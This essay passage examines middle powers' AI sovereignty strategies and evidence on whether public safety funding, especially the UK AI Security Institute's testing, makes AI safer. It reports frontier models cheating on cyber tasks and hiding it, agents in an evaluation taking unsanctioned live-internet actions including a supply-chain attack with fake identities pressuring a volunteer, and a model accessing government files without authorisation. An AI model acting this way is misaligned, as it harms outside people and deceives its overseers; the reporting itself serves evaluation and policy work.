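The two estimates differ so much mainly because the OECD-hosted essay counts the cost of training a model, which it projects will reach several billion dollars, while Leicht counts the full cost of building an organisation that can keep producing frontier models. His approach is closer to what reducing dependence requires, since a single good model would be out of date within a year or two.

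Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Together they have about 520 million people, so the project would cost about $240 per person a year, roughly 25 times what Canada's AI for All strategy costs per Canadian. That is about half a per cent of their combined GDP each year. Rich countries have paid that much in emergencies, but Leicht doesn't expect their governments to do so for a technology they still see as speculative.

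Even this project would run on American chips. To keep Washington from blocking them, Leicht proposes that the members threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American suppliers need. He calls this highly risky, because it would use up the members' best bargaining position. Washington could also offer one member a better deal to leave.

Current joint projects are much smaller and moving slowly. The OECD-hosted essay forecast that five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, would open by 2027, but the Commission didn't open the tender until July 2026. Together, the five would have about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan. Chatham House sees the value of sharing as mainly defensive, because a group is harder to isolate or coerce than one country. Sharing for that purpose requires far less money than building a frontier model. Governments could start with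 common rules for buying AI and joint negotiations with suppliers.

#### Reliable imports

The fourth strategy is to use foreign frontier models and try to make their supply dependable. In Leicht's version, which he calls "compute for access", a government helps major developers build data centres on its territory in return for a framework agreement that guarantees access for public bodies and sets the terms for private customers. He also recommends using several suppliers, making it easy to switch software between models, and running the most sensitive applications on a small amount of secure domestic computing.

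The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* applies a similar idea to Australia. The Centre, which argues against an Australian frontier model, says that Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model for vetted cyber security organisations. It wants Washington to give trusted allies priority access, with the most powerful models perhaps limited to security agencies and vetted defenders. Australia's AI Safety Institute could help test whether a model is safe enough to share, so safety funding might also give Australia some influence over access.

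However, a contract with a developer doesn't bind the developer's government, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) cites that episode and American sanctions that halted parts of the International Criminal Court's work, and concludes that governments control access, rather than markets or partnerships. An agreement between governments would be stronger, but it can stall, as Leicht says the technology deal between Britain and the United States has.

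Managed imports would need the least public money of the four strategies. Most of that money would go on portable software, secure computers and officials who understand the technology well enough to negotiate. Private companies could pay for most data centres. The government's leverage would come from the conditions it attached to land, electricity and permits. It would lose that leverage if it approved the data centres first and asked for access later.

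| Strategy | What public money pays for | Rough scale | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stack below the frontier | Compute, a domestic model and its renewal | Hundreds of millions of dollars to low billions, repeatedly | New chips and frontier capabilities |
| Specialisation | One or two industries | Depends on the industry | Models and cloud services, unless bargaining works |
| Shared model | Part of the training, plus domestic computers to run it | Several billion dollars per model, split between members | New chips and the partners' commitment |
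| Joint frontier project | A complete AI developer | About $500 billion over four years | New chips |
| Reliable imports | Portable software, secure computing and expert staff | Probably the smallest | Decisions by the supplier's government |

Governments can also combine these strategies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture of access guarantees, domestic computers for running models, open-weight models, regional cooperation and basic cyber security. Chatham House concludes that none of the strategies it describes guarantees full sovereignty.

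### Level or composition?

At the sums middle powers have spent so far, their exposure seems to depend more on what they buy than on how much they spend. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. It has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi, far more than any other country discussed here. After American export restrictions in 2023, it moved away from Chinese technology, became more reliant on the United States, and had to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Its investments in American companies may have made a cut-off less likely, but they haven't made the country better able to cope with one. Switzerland, which must have spent only a tiny fraction as much, can go on using Apertus in Ticino whatever the United States does.

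The earlier example of a country that had built its tax and benefits systems around one foreign product shows how this works. A cut-off would cost it $790 million, including $5 million for each week without AI. Suppose the government has $100 million to spend on reducing that loss:

- It builds a data centre that runs the same closed model. The developer can still withdraw the model, so the loss stays at $790 million.
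- It rewrites its software so that it can move to another model in 10 weeks for $60 million. The loss falls to $110 million.

The rewrite saves $680 million if the cut-off happens. Leaving aside its other benefits, such as a better position in price negotiations, it is worth its cost only if the chance of a cut-off while the software is in use exceeds about 15 per cent. A government that thought the risk was 5 per cent could reasonably decline to fund the rewrite and keep its budget low.

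Too little money can still make a country more exposed. A government with no computers can't run a large open-weight model, and one with no experts can't tell whether its software is portable. Past that minimum, extra money helps only if it goes to whichever layer would fail first. A much larger joint project, on Leicht's scale, might change this completely, but no middle power has tried one. The fourth premise is therefore true of some spending that middle powers can afford, but not of much that governments actually fund.

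This conclusion rests on a handful of well-known programmes, and nobody has measured exposure across countries in a way that would test it. The CNAS index records who supplies each project, but not which hospitals, tax offices or banks would stop working without those suppliers. A proper test would need data from each country on the money actually paid out for chips, cloud services, models and software; the supplier at each layer of a list of important services; and the time each service takes to switch suppliers, preferably measured in drills where staff turn the foreign system off.

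If only the level of spending mattered, countries with larger budgets would recover faster whatever they had bought. If what they bought mattered more, recovery times would differ widely between countries with similar budgets, and those that had paid for portable software and for computers they controlled would recover fastest. The June 2026 cut-off came too soon after the models' release to allow such a comparison. Drills would be more informative and would cost far less than a data centre.

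## How safety funding could make AI safer, and what studies of research funding show

It is hard to test whether public money for safety research makes AI safer, because success means that something bad didn't happen. Dependence on foreign AI is much easier to test, since a government could switch the systems off for a day.

A safety outcome is a change in how much serious harm AI systems cause, or in how likely they are to cause it. The effect of funding is the difference between that harm and the harm that would have occurred without the money. Accounts of safety programmes usually give other measures, such as money spent, researchers hired, papers published and models tested. An institute could test 30 models a year without reducing harm if developers ignored the results.

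### From money to less harm

Safety funding pays for researchers and computing time. The researchers produce findings, such as a flaw in a safeguard or a better way to monitor AI agents. For this to make AI safer, a developer has to change its model in response, or a government has to change its rules, and that change has to prevent some harm.

| Step | Possible measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
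| Money pays for researchers and compute | Extra people and computing hours, compared with unsuccessful applicants | The researchers would have found another funder, or they relabel their existing work |
| Researchers produce findings | New flaws or methods that other teams can confirm | The work is wrong, trivial or out of date when it appears |
| Developers or governments change what they do | Safeguards, release dates or rules that changed because of a finding | The developer ignores the finding or had already fixed the problem |
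| The change reduces harm | Fewer or milder incidents for the same amount of use | Attackers switch to another model, or users trust the safer model with riskier work |

Safety funding can lose some of its effect at each step, and these losses multiply. Suppose a government spends £10 million on safety research, and other funders would have paid for half of the work anyway. If a fifth of the remaining work leads to a usable finding and developers adopt a quarter of those findings, only £250,000 of the original sum has paid for work that changed anything. The programme could still be good value if one of those changes prevented a major cyber attack.

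Harm is the hardest part to measure. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its human editors rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in many languages, recently averaged 326 incidents a month, about eleven times the database's monthly rate in 2025. Both counts also rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, and a government that paid for better incident reporting would make its country look more dangerous.

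Test scores are an alternative, but they have problems too. Stanford HAI finds that nearly all frontier developers report results on capability tests, but few report results on safety and fairness tests. Several models that scored well on a safety test called AILuminate did worse when testers tried to trick them. Training a model to be safer can also make it less accurate, and its safety score wouldn't show this.

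### Why comparing countries cannot show the effect

Comparing each country's safety spending with the harm it suffers from AI is difficult because only about a dozen governments have a safety institute or similar body, and fewer publish a current budget. It may also be too early to compare them, since the oldest institutes date from November 2023 and research can take years to change what developers do.

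Countries that spend more also differ in other ways. Britain has strong universities and Google DeepMind's headquarters, both of which could affect AI safety whatever the government spent. A government may also spend more because it expects more attacks. The country would then have both high spending and many incidents, and the funding would falsely appear to have caused the harm.

Comparing countries would miss safety benefits that cross borders, even with a hundred similar countries and decades of data. If British-funded researchers find a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, users in Australia get the same safer model. Even if the research prevented half of all serious incidents worldwide, a comparison of Britain with Australia would show no difference. Because the benefits are shared, countries can also free ride on research that others fund.

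Tracking harm worldwide over time avoids the problem of borders, but the worst harms may be too rare for this to work. Suppose a certain kind of disaster would happen twice a decade on average, and research halves that rate. Even if the research achieved nothing, there would be a 41 per cent chance of at most one disaster in a decade, assuming disasters happen independently of one another, so a decade with one or none would be only weak evidence that the research worked.

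### What a sound test would need

A better test would compare projects or researchers instead of countries. A funder with more good applications than it can support could choose by lottery among those its reviewers rate about equally. It would then follow the winners and losers for several years and count the findings from each group that led a developer or government to change something. The people judging those changes shouldn't know who won a grant.

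Such a test would need many projects. Suppose one funded project in ten leads to a change, compared with one unfunded project in twenty. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 400 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Britain's Challenge Fund could pay for only 25 projects if each received the maximum grant.

Lotteries suit model testing less well, because there are few frontier developers and it would be hard to justify leaving a potentially dangerous model untested. Developers could instead write down their release plans and safeguards before they see an institute's results. Any later change to those plans or safeguards would be easier to attribute to the test, although this wouldn't show how much harm the change prevented.

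No published study appears to have tested AI safety funding in these ways, but economists have found good comparison groups in health, energy and defence research.

### What a grant changes

Funding agencies often rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are usually about as good as those just below it, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

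In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard research grants from the NIH, the US health research agency. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent on the roughly 14 papers the typical applicant would have published anyway. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because researchers who miss out on an NIH grant can often find money elsewhere.

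Comparing winning and losing applicants probably understates how many papers would be lost if the government closed the whole NIH programme. If a rejected applicant gets money from a foundation, the foundation has less for someone else, who may publish fewer papers as a result. The comparison doesn't capture that loss.

AI safety researchers can also get funding from philanthropists and companies, so a government that funds well-known academics may add less research than its budget suggests. It may add more by funding people who have no other support.

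Evidence on small companies supports this. Howell (2017), *Financing Innovation*, used applicants' rankings to study a US Department of Energy grant programme for small firms, with data from 1995 to 2013. The programme offers $150,000 for early tests and $1 million for later demonstrations, according to Howell's slides for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, according to a draft of the same study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014). It also increased patents, weighted by citations, by at least 30 per cent, according to the National Academies.

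The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money. Howell also finds it unlikely that the grants worked mainly by signalling a firm's quality to investors, so the money itself seems to have mattered.

Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that the larger grants slightly increased patents but had almost no other effect. Nearly 40 per cent of the firms that won an early grant never applied for a larger one, and Howell found signs that weaker firms were more likely to apply. The result may therefore be due more to which firms applied than to the size of the grants.

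Howell's results suggest that governments should fund AI safety through small grants to new research groups rather than large ones to established developers, which could pay for the work themselves. But the energy firms Howell studied hoped to sell a product, so private investors had a reason to add money after the grant. A group that studies how to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons may have few customers, so it could need public money for much longer.

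### Whether companies use public research

Publicly funded researchers don't control the most capable AI models, so their findings usually have to reach private developers to make those models safer. Similarly, in medicine, governments fund much of the basic science, but companies develop most drugs. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measures how much NIH funding increases the number of patents companies file.

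They divided NIH research into areas, each defined by a disease, a scientific topic and a year, and looked at the applications close to the funding cut-off in each area. If ten applications are that close, about five should win a grant. If seven win, the area has received a windfall of two grants that probably has little to do with how promising it is. If the money makes a difference, areas with larger windfalls should produce more company patents.

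Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents. This figure accounts for crowding out, which happens when companies do less research because the government does more. The count included related patents that didn't cite any NIH-funded work, so a drop in companies' other patents would have lowered it. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

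This is encouraging for AI safety because it shows that public research can change what private companies do. It also suggests that counting only projects labelled "AI safety" could miss useful findings from other fields, such as computer security.

Unlike a patent, which helps a drug company earn money, a safety finding may cost an AI developer money. For example, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked harmless requests more often, which is unlikely to attract customers. Developers will probably adopt findings that also make their products more reliable, but they may need pressure from governments or customers to adopt the rest.

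The health study by Azoulay and colleagues counted patents rather than deaths or illness, because linking health outcomes to particular grants would require strong assumptions. Linking grants to AI disasters that never happened will be even harder, since hospitals at least record deaths in detail.

Defence research offers evidence on whether public funding replaces private research spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) studied industries in OECD countries and individual French firms. Because a government might favour industries that are already growing, the paper used predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. The 2019 version found that 10 per cent more government-funded research in an industry led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research. The extra government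 funding also led companies in the same industry abroad to spend more on research, so a study that only compared countries' research spending would understate the effect.

These percentages don't carry over well to AI safety, where public budgets are tiny compared with private AI spending. If a government spent $100 million on research in an industry and companies spent $100 billion, then by these percentages another $10 million of public money would lead companies to spend at least $5 billion more, which isn't credible. The extra private research might also make AI more capable without making it safer. Companies could even cut their own safety testing if a public institute did it for them.

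### What it costs to change a scientist's field

Most AI researchers don't work on safety. A government that wants a larger safety field within a few years has to persuade some of them to switch, because training new researchers takes longer. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) is the most directly relevant of the five papers because it studies how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

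Myers used NIH grants reserved for particular topics to estimate how much money it takes to attract scientists whose work is further from a topic. As he explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the NIH might set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on opioid abuse or children's brain tumours. Scientists whose work is already close to the topic can apply easily, while others have to give up more of their existing research. Myers based his estimate on who applied and how much money was on offer.

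Myers found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes a lot of money. His 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. He described a move of that size as a small difference in practice. The abstract of the published paper gives no figure, so the draft's estimate is best treated as a rough guide. Myers also found that these targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

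If AI researchers were as hard to move into safety work, the roughly £15 million (about $20 million) in the Alignment Project would cover the extra cost of moving about 20 of them for one year. The Challenge Fund's grants of up to £200,000 would mostly attract people who already worked on safety or a closely related topic. These grants could still be useful but would do little to enlarge the field.

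Getting researchers to move into AI safety may take less money than getting biomedical researchers to change topics. A researcher who trains language models can study their safety with much the same software and chips, and doctoral students have little earlier work to give up. But AI companies pay very high salaries, which a public grant may not match. Applicants can also describe their existing projects as safety research, in which case the government pays them without changing what they study.

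### How much AI research is about safety

The number of safety papers shows whether the field is growing, but not why. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, uses a machine-learning model to identify safety research among English-language AI articles. The table combines the figures on ETO's *AI safety* page with its counts of all AI articles. An article with authors from two countries is counted for both countries.

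| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of its AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| France | 1,159 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2.5% | 176% | 70% |
| Japan | 931 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |
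| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Australia published 1,186 safety articles and fewer AI articles overall than France, so safety articles must make up at least 2.9 per cent of its AI articles. South Korea's share must be below 2 per cent, because it published fewer safety articles than Japan. The world average is about 3 per cent.

Germany's share is higher than Britain's, even though Britain has by far the best-funded safety institute. Most of these articles appeared before the institute could have influenced them, so the comparison doesn't show that the British spending was ineffective.

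ETO's broad definition of AI safety, set out in *How we define AI safety tools*, includes work on bias, explainability and systems that cope badly with unfamiliar data, as well as on keeping AI under human control. Comparisons between editions also need care. *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research for 2018 to 2023 and found American authors on 30 per cent of the safety articles. The newer figure for American authors is 21 per cent. Moving the period by one year is unlikely to explain such a large drop, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' affiliations.

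*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a narrower count, covering the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences. The share averages 1.9 per cent over the same six years as ETO's data. The analysis doesn't divide the papers by country.

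Much of this growth seems to have come without dedicated safety funding. In 2026, only 150 of 954 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list, compared with five of nine in 2019. The list is incomplete and the analysts probably missed some links, but it seems that many researchers moved into safety without a special grant. Switching would then be easier than Myers's results suggest, unless many of these researchers already worked on similar topics.

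Research on a topic can also grow first and attract funding later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of 323 events since 2005, finds that funding and research attention rarely rise together and that one often follows the other by years. If a country's budgets and publications have both grown, the government may therefore have been responding to an existing trend.

More papers don't necessarily mean safer AI. Ten teams can publish ten ways to trick the same chatbot, and each paper counts as much as one that leads every developer to fix a serious flaw. Publication counts are also weak evidence of whether researchers work on the most urgent problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but only nine were about control and three about biological risks. Even *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, which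 counts companies' safety publications, calls the link between its count and what matters dubious.

Some of the most useful safety work may never appear in these counts. If a government tester finds a way around a model's safeguards and tells the developer privately, the developer can fix the problem before release. The tester may have good reason not to write a paper, because publishing the details could help attackers.

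## What government safety institutes have achieved with their money

The safety institutes' work is a more direct test of public funding for AI safety than publication counts. The institutes have produced many findings, but it is harder to show that developers or governments acted on them, and harder still to show that any harm was avoided. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has by far the largest budget.

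### What the British tests have found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. A company can have commercial reasons to call its product dangerously powerful, so governments wanted independent confirmation. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could provide this because it had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023.

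AISI runs two kinds of cyber tests. One is a set of 95 short tasks covering skills such as breaking encryption and finding flaws in websites. The other uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The table adds later results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

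| Published in 2026 | Model | Cyber range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
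| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The differences on The Last Ones could be luck, since there were only ten attempts each, but the Zero Energy results are much harder to explain as luck.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Each model started with network access but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

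Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result therefore shows what these models can do to a well-built but unwatched network, not that they could get past a competent security team.

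In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government relying on the first estimate would have planned for much slower progress.

AISI also tests how models behave. In July 2026, it checked whether five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks. All five did, and most did not disclose it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating makes a score less reliable because the model may have used a shortcut instead of the skill the test is meant to measure.

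Government tests can also find problems that a developer's own results don't show. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks hide malicious code in software that other people will install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes a different simulation, apparently OpenAI's own, in which GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. Those results alone would have made the new model look safer across the board.

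### Tools, grants and the international report

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) free software for running evaluations, may be its most widely useful product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. None of them has to, so their choice is good evidence that Inspect is useful. In June 2026, AISI published a guide to the rest of its testing software, partly for organisations that want to build "their own AISI".

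Sharing tools lets a national budget achieve more than spending tables show. If ten institutes would each have spent £1 million writing similar software, and Britain's institute releases its version for free, the other nine save £9 million in total, none of which appears in Britain's figures.

AISI's grants are harder to judge because most of the work is too recent to have changed how developers build models. In February 2026, it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project and put its total funding at £27 million, up from about £15 million the year before. If all of that went to these projects, each would get £450,000 on average. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because grants could distract its technical staff from work that only they can do.

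AISI also coordinated the first edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report summarises the research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares the report to the work of the UN's climate panel. A shared summary is probably most valuable to governments that can't afford to review the research themselves, but it would be very difficult to trace a particular law or safeguard back to the report.

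### Whether anyone acted on the findings

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, so it is the government's own claim, and it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

Developers have confirmed that government testing led to some fixes. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these had led to fixes. Anthropic said that government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions. It redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

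These are the best documented cases of institutes changing what developers do, because the companies themselves confirm the changes. But the companies like to appear cooperative, and their own testers might have found the same weaknesses a little later.

Government testing can also miss things. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around them.

There is no sign that the Zero Energy result delayed a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But OpenAI had already rated the cyber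 risk of both Astra models "critical", so it would probably have added those safeguards anyway.

The British government acted on the result quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, and take old systems offline if they can't be properly protected. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test mainly made it more urgent. AISI also shared its findings with the prime minister before he called for a clear line on keeping AI under human control, although he might have said the same without them.

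AISI's tests had helped to shape government work by June 2026. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) cites them in describing trials of frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. It adds that simulated tests give only a limited picture of how useful the models are in practice.

None of this shows that serious harm has fallen. Shortly before the Zero Energy results came out, a cyber attack that reportedly involved AI cut millions of British benefit claimants off from many online services for days. Attacks might have been worse without AISI's work, so this doesn't prove that the work failed. Developers' records would be better evidence. If a developer fixed a weakness that AISI had reported and then logged 500 attempts to exploit it, the fix would have blocked at least some of them.

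### When an evaluation went wrong

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs evaluating seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The true difference between the models may be smaller than it looks, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

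In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concluded that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

Some of the causes were AISI's own decisions. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agents to treat the task as impossible within its intended limits. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and hadn't reviewed that decision quickly enough as models improved.

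AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. It resumed most evaluations around the end of September. The Zero Energy tests ran without internet access.

The incident led to better practice at AISI and gave other evaluators a detailed account of what to avoid, which counts in favour of public testing. But it also shows that even the best-funded government institute can create the kind of risk it is funded to reduce.

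### What the smaller institutes have produced

The smaller institutes' clearest results have come from joint work. In 2025, the international network tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyber security. Singapore also led a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others.

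This is probably the best example of useful specialisation on a small budget. An institute in London or San Francisco can't easily judge whether a model's answer in Malay is harmful, and Singapore didn't need special access from developers to test open-weight models. But the result doesn't show that any developer then improved its safeguards in those languages.

Japan's institute has focused on guidance. In 2024, it published guides on what to evaluate in an AI system and how to red-team it (attack it to find weaknesses). Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, notes that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on an American framework. Adapting another country's standards can be good value for a small team, though it may add little to what developers already know.

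South Korea took part in both joint tests, and Seoul hosted the network's July 2026 meeting on evaluation methods. As with Japan, there seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer changing a model because of the South Korean institute.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute mostly supports research. It contributed C$1 million (about £550,000) to the Alignment Project, whose 60 grants average £450,000. That would pay for little more than one project, but Canadian researchers can learn from all of them. The institute also has a research partnership with Cohere, according to BetaKit. This could give it closer access to a Canadian developer, though Cohere's models are less capable than those that most worry safety researchers.

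Australia's institute is too new to judge. It may soon have a lot of work, because the prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

### Sharing capacity with Australia and Canada

Britain has signed agreements that could let smaller institutes benefit from its larger budget. In May 2026, the British and Australian governments agreed that their institutes would share information on frontier models, exchange research findings and work together on good testing practice. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges.

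The agreement with Canada, renewed in October 2026, is a little more specific. The Cabinet Office announced that the two countries would share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries also plan to make their security standards compatible, so that each can recognise practices approved in the other.

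Sensitive reports from AISI could help Canada more than a modest budget increase, because AISI can't publish everything it learns about unreleased models. If a warning reached Ottawa two weeks before a model's release, officials could protect important systems in time. But neither announcement guarantees Canada or Australia access to the models themselves, and AISI may need a developer's permission to share its results.

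A published joint evaluation would be a good sign that such an agreement works. AISI has carried out several with the American institute, including tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and of Kimi K3 in 2026. By late October 2026, it had listed none with Canada or Australia alone.

When governments share test results, an interruption in one country also affects the others. If Canada and Australia rely on British tests, all three lose information when Britain loses access to a model, as happened in September 2026.

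### Access that money does not buy

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, comparable American bodies did get access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

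Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. American officials wanted to secure their own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration dropped the request after 17 days, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the British AI minister.

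AISI's budget and staff were essentially the same before, during and after those 17 days. The American institute reportedly gets about a ninth as much money but had agreements with five large developers by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer's location and its government's wishes can therefore matter more for access than an institute's budget.

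Money still helps institutes get access to models indirectly. Developers have more reason to share a model with testers who will find something useful and keep the model secure, and such testers are expensive. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, though not Mythos 5.1.

Voluntary access can also make an institute less independent. Iyer describes concerns that institutes could grow too close to the companies they need to work with. A tester who expects to lose access after a harsh report may write a gentler one, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

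### Changes that came from government orders and law

The largest documented changes to model releases in 2026 came from government pressure. In June, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then agreed to a White House request to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The administration calls such cooperation voluntary, but Quartz (2026) describes a state-curated list of who could use the model.

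The letter thus changed a release more than years of testing had. It also showed the danger of acting with little published evidence. A government that can stop a model needs people who can judge whether to do so, and safety institutes can provide them.

The EU AI Office has the clearest legal powers of any safety body in a middle power. It can request information from developers and fine them. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how far its influence reaches. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just prepare extra paperwork for Europe. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and because making a separate version for each market would be expensive, the European rules would in effect apply worldwide.

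If the second view is right, some safety improvements that seem to result from British testing may be due to European law. The two can also work together, since a developer may fix a weakness that AISI reports partly to meet its obligations in Europe. Nobody has published evidence that separates these effects.

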